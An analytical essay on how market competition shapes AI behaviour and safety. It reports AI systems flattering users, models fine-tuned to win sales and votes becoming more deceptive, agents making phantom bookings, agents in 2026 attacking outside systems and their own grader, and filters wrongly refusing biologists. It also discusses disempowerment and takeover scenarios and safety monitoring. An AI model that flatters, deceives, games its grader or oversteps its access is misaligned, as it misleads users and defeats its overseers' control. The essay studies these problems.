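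Their survey of 54 other models from eight companies fits this reading. Given the experiment's opening messages, every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has also shown no significant upward trend since 2024. If users rewarded flattery without limit, developers would presumably have made their models more flattering by now.

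### What the training data reward

Users also influence assistants by choosing which of two or more answers they prefer, because developers train on these comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three public collections of such choices. It separated agreement with users' sound claims from agreement with unsound ones.

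In all three collections, the preferred answer and the alternative were most often equally agreeable. Where the two differed, the more agreeable answer won more often. Its lead was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built with paid crowdworkers, and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between models. The lead was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to capture a range of values. Much of the lead came from cases where the user was right.

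Some cases are worse than the averages. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, voters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Of the three collections, Chatbot Arena most resembles a market, since its voters are members of the public choosing whichever answer they prefer. Its large gap is also on the kind of question that Cheng and colleagues studied. But developers decide whose judgements to train on and how to weight them, so users' tastes alone don't determine how sycophantic an assistant is.

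Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalization, which in theory lets competing providers serve every user. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points. An assistant can use what it knows about someone to meet her needs or to guess what she would like to hear.

### The level people like and the level that helps them

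Suppose users are happiest with an assistant that takes their side 70% of the time, but would do best with one that takes it 50% of the time. A developer that offers 50% or 90% loses customers to one that offers 70%, so competition keeps every developer at 70%. This prevents more extreme flattery, but no developer can move alone to the 50% that is best for users without losing business.

The gap between the two levels depends on the task. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the default chatbot helped people, although 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. On tasks with a right answer, it reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it raised points they had overlooked. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push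 people further apart.

The version with extra sycophancy had no significant effect on that gap. It made people more certain of their answers than the default did, but apparently reduced their errors less. The experiment didn't include an assistant less sycophantic than the default, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped more. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two complaint emails with feedback from one of their four versions. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so flattery seems to have done little harm in this easy task.

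Personal advice looks worse. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Over three weeks, those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it where people might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship. Compared with users of the neutral chatbot, users of the sycophantic one felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before.

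The effect is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. If the effect is real, users have almost no chance of detecting it, because finding it took a randomized comparison among more than a thousand people, and each participant could observe only their own experience with a chatbot they liked.

Preferring a sycophantic assistant isn't always a mistake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025 and found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek affirmation on purpose. Someone who wants comfort and gets it is a satisfied customer. But the guarantees of the competition theorems don't cover someone who wants sound advice and mistakes comfort for it, as Cheng's participants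 seem to have done when they called the flattering chatbot objective.

### How much power GPT-4o's users had

Users pushed OpenAI in both directions over GPT-4o within four months. The April 2025 update drew complaints within days of its release, and OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the earlier version. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Users in the company's trial had liked the update, which is a good reason to distrust quick approval as a measure of what people want.

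On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes a user who had relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay" and did not need a better coding model. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told protesting users on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that customers had been leaving. By 12 August all paying users had the model back, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal. OpenAI gave 15 days' notice when it announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January 2026.

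*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) identifies two main reasons for the #Keep4o protests. People had built GPT-4o into their work, and many had come to regard it as a companion. When they could no longer choose the model, their private grievances became a protest about fairness and autonomy. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted the movement's posts by theme. About 30% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI, and almost 10% concerned users' rights and how companies should govern AI.

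Their attachment doesn't mean that the model was good for them. Shortly before removing GPT-4o, OpenAI admitted in a post quoted by Willison that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. But people who had used GPT-4o to write fiction or do their jobs lost a tool that worked for them, and they could judge for themselves whether it worked.

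In response to the protest, OpenAI kept GPT-4o available for six more months, but only to paying users. At the end, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates demand, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and paying users had to select it over a newer default. Before August, the default had instead raised GPT-4o's use. Willison notes that many people used it simply because ChatGPT gave it to them. Usage figures like these partly reflect OpenAI's decisions about which models to offer and which to make the default.

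Users had more influence over later models' traits than over the survival of any one model. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, user feedback helped shape GPT-5.1, which OpenAI then removed from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. Subscribers can cancel, complain and sometimes get a decision reversed, but they can't keep a model if the developer has the only copies, as they could if they had downloaded an open-weight model.

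### Purchases that users can check

A programmer can run the code an assistant gives her, and if it fails, she knows within minutes, even if the assistant flattered her. GitHub chose its Copilot models partly for their coding performance, and in the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, accuracy rose when wrong answers cost money. People also seem to use AI more readily for this kind of work. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants asked for a chatbot more often on tasks that were complex or had a right answer, and less often on moral ones.

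Users can only partly check even technical work. Code can pass every test they thought of and still contain a security hole. Naveed and Fain describe an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help with a technical task made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions. Beginners need correction most, but they are also the least able to notice when an assistant fails to provide it.

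Advice is much harder to check, because a user who follows it never sees what would have happened otherwise. If a chatbot encourages her to stop speaking to her sister and the next year goes well, she can't tell whether it would have gone better if she had apologized. In 1973, the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called purchases that are this hard to judge credence goods. Their examples included repairs, where the customer depends on the seller to say what needs fixing. Companionship is even harder to judge, because the pleasure is immediate and any harm to other relationships develops slowly. These uses are common. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI.

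Some users have found ways to test advice anyway. Noshin and colleagues describe people who put the same question to ChatGPT's competitors, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed. One entrepreneur gave ChatGPT deliberately weak business ideas, and it endorsed them all. Others posed as a different person. This would work well for a quarrel, because an assistant that backs both sides gives little evidence of who is right. These checks take little effort, but people run them only once they suspect flattery, so someone who believes her assistant is objective has no reason to try them.

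Developers sell the same models for coding and for advice. Pressure from programmers may therefore make an assistant's advice better informed, but not necessarily franker. It can even protect a flattering model, as gains in coding helped protect the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025.

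## When an assistant serves its customer at other people's expense

A user who can check everything an assistant does for her may still be happy with one that harms other people. A restaurant owner, for example, may be happy with an assistant that writes false reviews of a competitor. A shop or a political campaign could also be happy with an assistant that wins sales or votes by misleading people.

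### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens to language models that learn from success with an audience. "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice things they value. The researchers had two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They told the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source.

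For each item, a model wrote two versions of a message, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, chose between them while playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model only on the version most characters preferred. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions, so it could learn which parts of a message had worked. The trained models then competed against the untrained originals on 1,024 new items for each job.

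A larger model, GPT-4o, checked every message for misconduct. A sales pitch failed if it would probably count as unfair or deceptive under American consumer law. A campaign statement or post counted as disinformation if it contained any number not in the source. GPT-4o also looked for populist phrases such as "the system is broken" in the campaign statements, and for encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts in the posts.

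In the headline results, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so 7.5% means that the trained model won 57.5% of its contests with the original. The increases in misconduct are instead relative to the original model's rate of misconduct, which was sometimes very low.

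| Misconduct | Headline increase | Messages before training | Messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches (Llama) | 14.0% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation (Qwen) | 22.3% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Populist campaign language (Qwen) | 12.5% | 26.69% | 30.01% |
| Social media disinformation (Qwen) | 188.6% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The 14.0% increase amounts to about three more deceptive sales pitches out of 1,024. The increase on social media is much more serious, from about 17 posts to 49.

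Two of the three headline pairs also combine figures from different training runs. Llama's 6.3-point gain in sales came from rejection fine-tuning, which increased deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase in deception came from text feedback, which raised sales by 5.9 points. The election pair combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. In the run where Llama gained 4.9 points, its own disinformation rose by 26.2%, which is slightly worse than the headline figure.

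The pattern has exceptions. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell by 28.9%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and deceptive marketing again increased for both models under both methods, although four of the eight increases in deceptive marketing across the two audiences were smaller than the variation between repeated checks by GPT-4o. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four cases.

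A language model pretending to be Dorothy may not choose as a shopper would, so the researchers also showed 38 people pairs of Llama's pitches for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, while the simulated audience had preferred it 55.9% of the time. This largely resolves the doubt for sales, but the researchers didn't test the election or social media pitches on people. Participants in the sales test also didn't spend any money, and they couldn't return a disappointing product or warn other buyers.

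The base rates suggest a more hopeful reading than the paper's title. After training, Llama won about six more contests in every hundred, while the share of deceptive pitches rose by only about a third of a percentage point. Detected deception can therefore explain very little of the gain, and a seller who removed the deceptive pitches would keep nearly all of it. However, GPT-4o may have missed subtler exaggeration. The experiment also lacks a comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change comes from competition and how much from fine-tuning itself.

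These models didn't always serve the seller's interests either. One trained version described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material and the model's instructions told it to stick to the description. A seller who could be sued for that has a reason to want a more careful model, but a campaign that benefits from populist language usually doesn't. Developers can refuse this kind of work, and OpenAI's systems rejected the researchers' attempt to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini for the election task because they classified it as unsafe. However, a campaign could do the same training on an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

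### Agents that compete for the same tables

Assistants can also harm each other's users without deceiving their own. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine three rival reservation agents in San Francisco that learn to hold tables by booking them for diners who don't exist. The restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people have been unable to eat out, although each agent has done its job well.

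A hypothetical example shows why no agent stops over-booking. Suppose the restaurants have 360 tables and each of the three agents needs tables for 160 parties. The restaurants can't tell real requests from phantom ones, so they divide the tables in proportion to requests. An honest agent requests 160 tables. An agent that over-books requests 320, half of them under invented names. It fills half of the phantom tables it wins with parties that are still waiting, and the rest stay empty.

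If every agent is honest, each seats 120 parties. If one over-books, it makes half the requests and wins 180 tables, 90 real and 90 phantom. It seats 90 + 45 = 135 parties, while each rival seats 90. The other cases follow the same way.

| Rivals that over-book | Parties seated by an honest agent | Parties seated by an agent that over-books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 135 |
| One | 90 | 108 |
| Both | 72 | 90 |

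In every row, an agent seats more of its own users if it over-books, so all three do. Each then seats 90 parties instead of 120, and 90 tables stand empty. This is a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource gains by taking more, but together they ruin it. Diners can't fix this by switching agents, because each diner is better served by an agent that over-books.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that making the agents more capable wouldn't solve the problem and might worsen it, since a better optimizer exploits opportunities faster. They blame AI researchers' habit of training and testing systems in environments that don't react to them. A strategy that exploits past patterns gives everyone else a reason to change their behaviour, which destroys the patterns.

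The restaurant evening is fiction, but researchers have seen similar failures in simulations, and the paper cites two examples. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had groups of language models share resources such as a fishery, and most of the models they tested used up the resources. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020), pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, which benefited their owners at customers' expense.

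### Changing what over-booking pays

Charging the agent a deposit that it loses whenever a table stays empty would directly change its payoff from over-booking. Suppose each seated party is worth $30 to the agent. When its rivals are honest, over-booking gains it 15 parties, worth $450, and leaves 45 tables empty, so a deposit above $10 makes over-booking unprofitable. When both rivals over-book, it gains 18 parties, worth $540, and leaves only 30 tables empty, so the deposit has to exceed $18. With a deposit between $10 and $18, honest agents would stay honest, but agents that already over-book would keep doing so. A restaurant that sets its deposit while agents are honest might therefore find it too small to stop over-booking once the practice has spread.

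Reputation can deter over-booking without a deposit if restaurants keep a record of no-shows. If only one agent over-books, it gains 15 parties tonight, but it would lose 120 tomorrow if the restaurants shut it out. A one in eight chance of being caught would therefore cancel the gain. But the threat of being shut out won't deter an agent that can come back under a new name, so restaurants need a way to identify each agent.

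Wladawsky-Berger (2026) describes two ways to establish identity. A platform can require users to log in before they deal with anyone, although one user could still send out many agents. Alternatively, people can prove that they are unique individuals, for instance with biometrics, but this would work only if many people and businesses adopted the same system. In the restaurant game, limiting each verified diner to one booking would make phantom requests impossible. But diners would have to identify themselves to book a table, which many people would reasonably dislike.

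Liability makes the agent's owner pay for the harm afterwards. When only one agent over-books, it takes 30 tables from each rival, so compensating the 60 displaced parties in full would cost its owner four times what the agent gained. But fault is hard to prove, because a diner who can't find a table doesn't know whose phantom booking took it. Liability works much better for the false claim about the silicone watch case, because the buyer has both the pitch and the product as evidence.

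The agents themselves could also agree to stop. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle such conflicts by bargaining if they know who holds which rights and if making a deal costs nothing. In practice, thousands of strangers can't negotiate over every nuisance. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI agents could make this possible by negotiating on everyone's behalf. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues likewise expect agents to dramatically reduce the costs of searching and negotiating. Obadia (2026), in a research programme for the British funding agency ARIA, adds that agents could cheaply verify things for the people they represent.

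Verification is the hardest part of the restaurant case. The three agents would readily promise to stop, since each would seat 30 more parties, but each would then gain by breaking its promise. The ease of booking by software also causes some of the trouble, because few people would spend a Friday telephoning forty restaurants under false names. Bargaining by software will probably work best where the parties can see whether the others keep their promises and everyone affected is represented.

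Andrei and Garlappi (2025) point out in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* that taxes require precise knowledge of the harm, while bargaining requires that there be no obstacles to a deal. They propose payments based on how far someone's action departs from the market average, at a price tied to an outcome that everyone can observe. Under such a scheme, an agent that requested more tables than average would pay more on nights when more tables stood empty, and nobody would have to prove which requests were phantom. The average would have to account for the number of users each agent serves, or an honest agent would pay more just because it had more users.

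### Competition that no longer needs people

Two well-known arguments extend this problem from restaurant tables to the whole economy. Andrew Critch's 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "production web" in which companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, because they can make deals faster than companies that wait for people. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard for a court or regulator to identify any harm. By the time people realize that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. Eventually the web uses up or destroys resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

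Critch tells the story three times. In one version managers lose their jobs first, and in another engineers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but companies move to countries with looser rules. Those countries grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way, because whoever slows production is replaced under competitive pressure. Critch therefore recommends reducing that pressure and building more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other, as well as making individual AI systems safe.

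*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over companies. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and by the paper's figures about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. Companies therefore make what people want because people have money to spend, which they have largely because companies need their work. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, most people lose their wages and, with them, their influence as customers. Strikes also stop working when employers can replace the strikers with software.

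Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and some reason to listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might become less responsive too. This complicates the obvious remedy of taxing AI and sharing out the money, because people would rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed their taxes.

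Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment when people need something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose people now spend 70 of every 100 units spent in the economy, and the economy then grows tenfold while their share falls to 10%. Their spending rises from 70 units to 100, so they look better off. But if everyone, including AI-run businesses, spends the same fraction of their budget on land, people's share of the land falls from 70% to 10%. People could then be unable to afford somewhere to live, even if they had more entertainment than ever.

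The example assumes that people don't control what AI-run businesses spend. If they own the businesses and can direct the profits, their share needn't fall even if nobody works. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning stock or receiving a basic income could keep people prosperous, but doubt that people would keep control of systems too fast and complicated to supervise. The argument therefore depends less on job losses than on whether ownership and votes still give people real power once their labour has lost its value.

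### Whether aligned assistants would be enough

Critics of the production web reply that it is really a story about misaligned systems. They argue that an AI manager that served its company's shareholders would warn them that their air was running out and spend company money to prevent it. Defenders answer that competition can erode this loyalty with the owners' consent. A board that reviews its AI manager's decisions every week loses business to rivals that don't, so it stops its reviews, even though it wishes all the other boards would resume theirs.

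The critics are right that the story's ending is hard to reach unless many systems fail to warn the people they work for. The board example is also partly an alignment failure, since a manager that can be trusted only under weekly review isn't well aligned. But good alignment doesn't remove the earlier conflicts. A reply to *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which accepts correction and acts as an extension of its user, would solve the problem. The reservation agents could fully meet that description and still make phantom bookings, because each diner would know about the bookings and could forbid them at any time, but would still want a table.

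Whether well-informed people would stop a disaster depends partly on how many of them have to agree. Suppose abandoning a safeguard gains a company 3 and does 30 of damage, spread evenly over all the companies facing the same choice. If there are three companies, each bears 10 of the damage it causes, which is more than the 3 it gains, so it keeps the safeguard. If there are a hundred, each bears only 0.3 and abandons it. Competition among many providers protected the user in the theorems on biased advice, but here it weakens each company's reason for restraint. This is also why critics put their hope in governments. A few large states could restrain the companies they control, and each would suffer a large part of any catastrophe. In his third version, Critch warns that these states might compete for the companies instead.

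The outcome also depends on how much growth a company loses by looking after people. If it loses one percentage point a year, it takes about 70 years to end up half the size of a ruthless company that started at the same size, which leaves time for laws and treaties. If it loses ten points, it takes about seven years. Neither Critch nor Kulveit and colleagues establish which figure is closer to the truth, and the case for urgency depends heavily on it.

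*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another reply, rates this kind of failure about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It suggests that people could deal with the problems as they emerge, and that handing decisions to aligned AI might be an improvement because human decision-makers can be selfish and incompetent. The estimate is one person's guess, but the point about handing over decisions is fair, because people who can take a decision back haven't lost control of it.

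Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organize, and societies have often changed how they use a technology after seeing its effects. Omitting these responses leaves a serious gap in a forecast that covers decades. But resistance doesn't always favour human control. The best-organized protest by AI users so far demanded that OpenAI keep GPT-4o running, and Jedlička's list of social forces includes attachment to AI.

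Bargaining protects people less here than it does diners competing for a table. A diner can offer money or threaten to go elsewhere, but people whose work nobody needs would have to rely on their property, their votes and the willingness of others to respect them. Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI influence, strengthening human control over institutions, and tracking how much of the economy AI systems control and how many major corporate decisions they make. They concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for the whole problem. With tracking, people could at least see whether their influence was shrinking while they still had enough of it to respond.

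## Why competing developers cut or raise their effort on safety

In the game between two developers, a company either does safety work or skips it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each developer choose how careful to be. Its model makes it possible to calculate how the danger changes when more developers join a race or learn more about each other.

### A race with one winner

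In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

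A team can gain at most one point by abandoning caution, while teams' capabilities can differ by as much as µ. When µ is large, capability therefore matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its caution by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster, which matters only in the 1/n of cases where the team wins. In equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

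se ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (en),

or complete caution if that comes to more than 1. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each one is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, while the advantage from cutting corners stays the same.

If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x ÷ (en − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take more risk. If everyone knows everything, the leader's caution rises with its lead. Suppose e is 0.5, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and it chooses s = 0.4. The second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the leader win. To overtake, it would have to choose a caution below 0.2, which would get it no more than staying behind, so it stays behind. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it. The leader's caution is therefore its lead divided by e.

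The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here, adding teams or hostility never lowers the risk, and more information raises it. Some other values of µ give different results. With µ = 1, two teams and moderate hostility (e = 0.5), learning each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. When ability matters a lot (µ = 5) and teams know only their own capability, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

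AI developers publish their models' benchmark scores, so the last column is probably closest to the real market. The model's other assumptions are less realistic. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts point out in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that the model's teams never adapt to each other over time and face no rewards or penalties for their conduct. The teams also do no harm unless they win.

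*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) changes that last assumption and reaches a different conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, every player has a product, and looser restrictions make it stronger. The least restricted product determines the risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Abandoning all restrictions is always an equilibrium, because a player can't reduce the risk by restricting its own product when a rival's is unrestricted. Whether a more careful equilibrium can last depends only on the player that most wants to win, not on how many players there are.

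In this model, the pressure to loosen restrictions is usually greatest with two competitors, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the contest when there are many. Suppose the competitor keenest to win values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, going from two competitors to five then cuts the pressure by about a third. But if that competitor values winning at ten times the loss, the same change raises the pressure by 28%.

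The incidents of 2026 support Polborn's assumption about harm. Models from several developers got into other organizations' systems during training and testing, and this did not depend on any of those developers winning a race.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between developers over many rounds. Developers share the market's revenue in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Careful developers pay for safety work. Careless ones move faster, but they may suffer a disaster that wipes out their earnings, and they earn nothing in a round if inspectors catch them. Some developers start out careful and then copy whatever their rival did in the previous round. Over time, developers adopt the strategies of those that earn more.

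When the prize is close and much larger than ordinary revenue, speed matters most. Suppose careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones, and the prize is worth 100 per round at the careful pace. Two careful developers get 50 each per round. If careless developers avoid disaster, one facing a careful developer takes the whole prize sooner and gets 150 per round, while two facing each other get 75 each.

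| Risk of disaster from carelessness | Two careful developers | A careless one against a careful one | Two careless developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 each | 120 against 0 | 60 each |
| 60% | 50 each | 60 against 0 | 30 each |
| 70% | 50 each | 45 against 0 | 22.5 each |
| 90% | 50 each | 15 against 0 | 7.5 each |

At a risk of 60%, developers again face a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, the first developer to cut corners would get 45 instead of 50. But if half of all developers are already careless, they average 33.75 while the careful ones average 25, so carelessness spreads. At 90%, careful developers do better even when half are careless.

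The two boundaries depend only on speed. Developers are better off if all of them are careful when

risk > 1 − 1 ÷ speed,

and imitation makes them careful when

risk > 1 − 1 ÷ (3 × speed).

At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where regulation is needed. Above it, developers are careful without regulation. Below it is the "innovation zone", where everyone benefits from carelessness and safety rules do harm. With more teams, at least one is more likely to cut corners and win, so the dilemma zone grows until the zone of voluntary caution disappears.

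If the prize is far off, revenue from each round matters more, speed matters less than the chance of being caught, and careful developers usually prevail. Under some combinations of low or moderate risk and imperfect inspection, developers stay careful even though they would all earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking in these cases, for example by inspecting less.

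That advice defines welfare narrowly, as the developers' average payoff. In the table's first row, two careless developers together gain 20 more than two careful ones. If their disasters harm everyone else by more than 20 on average, a safety rule would be worth having. So the finding that regulation can do harm doesn't carry over to products whose failures mostly hurt other people.

Which regime the AI market is in depends partly on what developers expect. They already earn a lot from each release, which favours caution. But Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and a company that believes in a prize that large has a reason to hurry.

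### Safety that customers can see

An agent that deletes a customer's files or pretends to have run a test is both unsafe and a bad product. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release better models has therefore also produced better alignment tools. His main example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to elicit deception, sabotage or flattery from a model in realistic conversations, which a second model then scores. This gave developers a score to improve, and over 2025 the scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made significant progress, but xAI did not.

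The scores are good evidence that alignment can improve under competition, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement, since xAI faced the same rivals. They also cover only behaviour that an auditor can provoke in a test. Rinehart himself doesn't assume the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

Use can also reveal faults that tests miss. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for long periods had shown unwanted behaviour during limited use by its own employees, which the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, and strengthened the model and its safeguards before restoring access.

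This kind of correction works for faults that show up often. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million runs, a customer who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing the fault, so it will hardly affect which agent she buys. Yet across a billion runs a year, the fault would occur about a thousand times. Customers also have little reason to punish a developer for a fault whose victims are strangers, or for one that appears only during training.

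Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to compete on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this a "race to the top", as opposed to the race to the bottom that commercial incentives encourage. In a second essay that November, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei explained one way this works. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

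Recruits and staff may well be better judges than customers, because they can see safety work that never reaches the product, and they can also leave. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, according to Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. But Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice just to show that they would fit in. He also objects that when Anthropic builds frontier models to set an example, it gives its rivals another reason to hurry.

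Developers are also slow to copy each other's safety practices. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. A race to the top can raise average safety standards while leaving one developer far behind, and in Polborn's model the developer with the lowest standards determines everyone's risk.

Competition directly penalizes some safety measures because customers notice and dislike them. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons also block legitimate questions, often enough that biologists joke about them. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. Biologists notice every wrongful refusal, but people protected from an attack will never know that the filters helped them.

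### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that graded their work. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It said that new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays", and that monitoring alone now took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to produce their output.

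Before the attack, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run in which models used tools. In race models, developers neglect precautions that customers can't see, and this gap looks like an example. But OpenAI may simply have underestimated what its agents could do.

The pause is harder to explain by customer demand. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, so OpenAI was paying for something most buyers would never notice. The pause is still consistent with the race models. In Han and colleagues' model, developers voluntarily choose caution when carelessness is dangerous enough to themselves, and after the attack OpenAI had more reason to think it was.

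There are other explanations. OpenAI's own safety policy sets stricter standards for models with critical hacking abilities, and the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have them. The attack was also public, so OpenAI had to consider how regulators and the press would react. And agents that attack their grader spoil their own training, which gives a developer a purely technical reason to stop.

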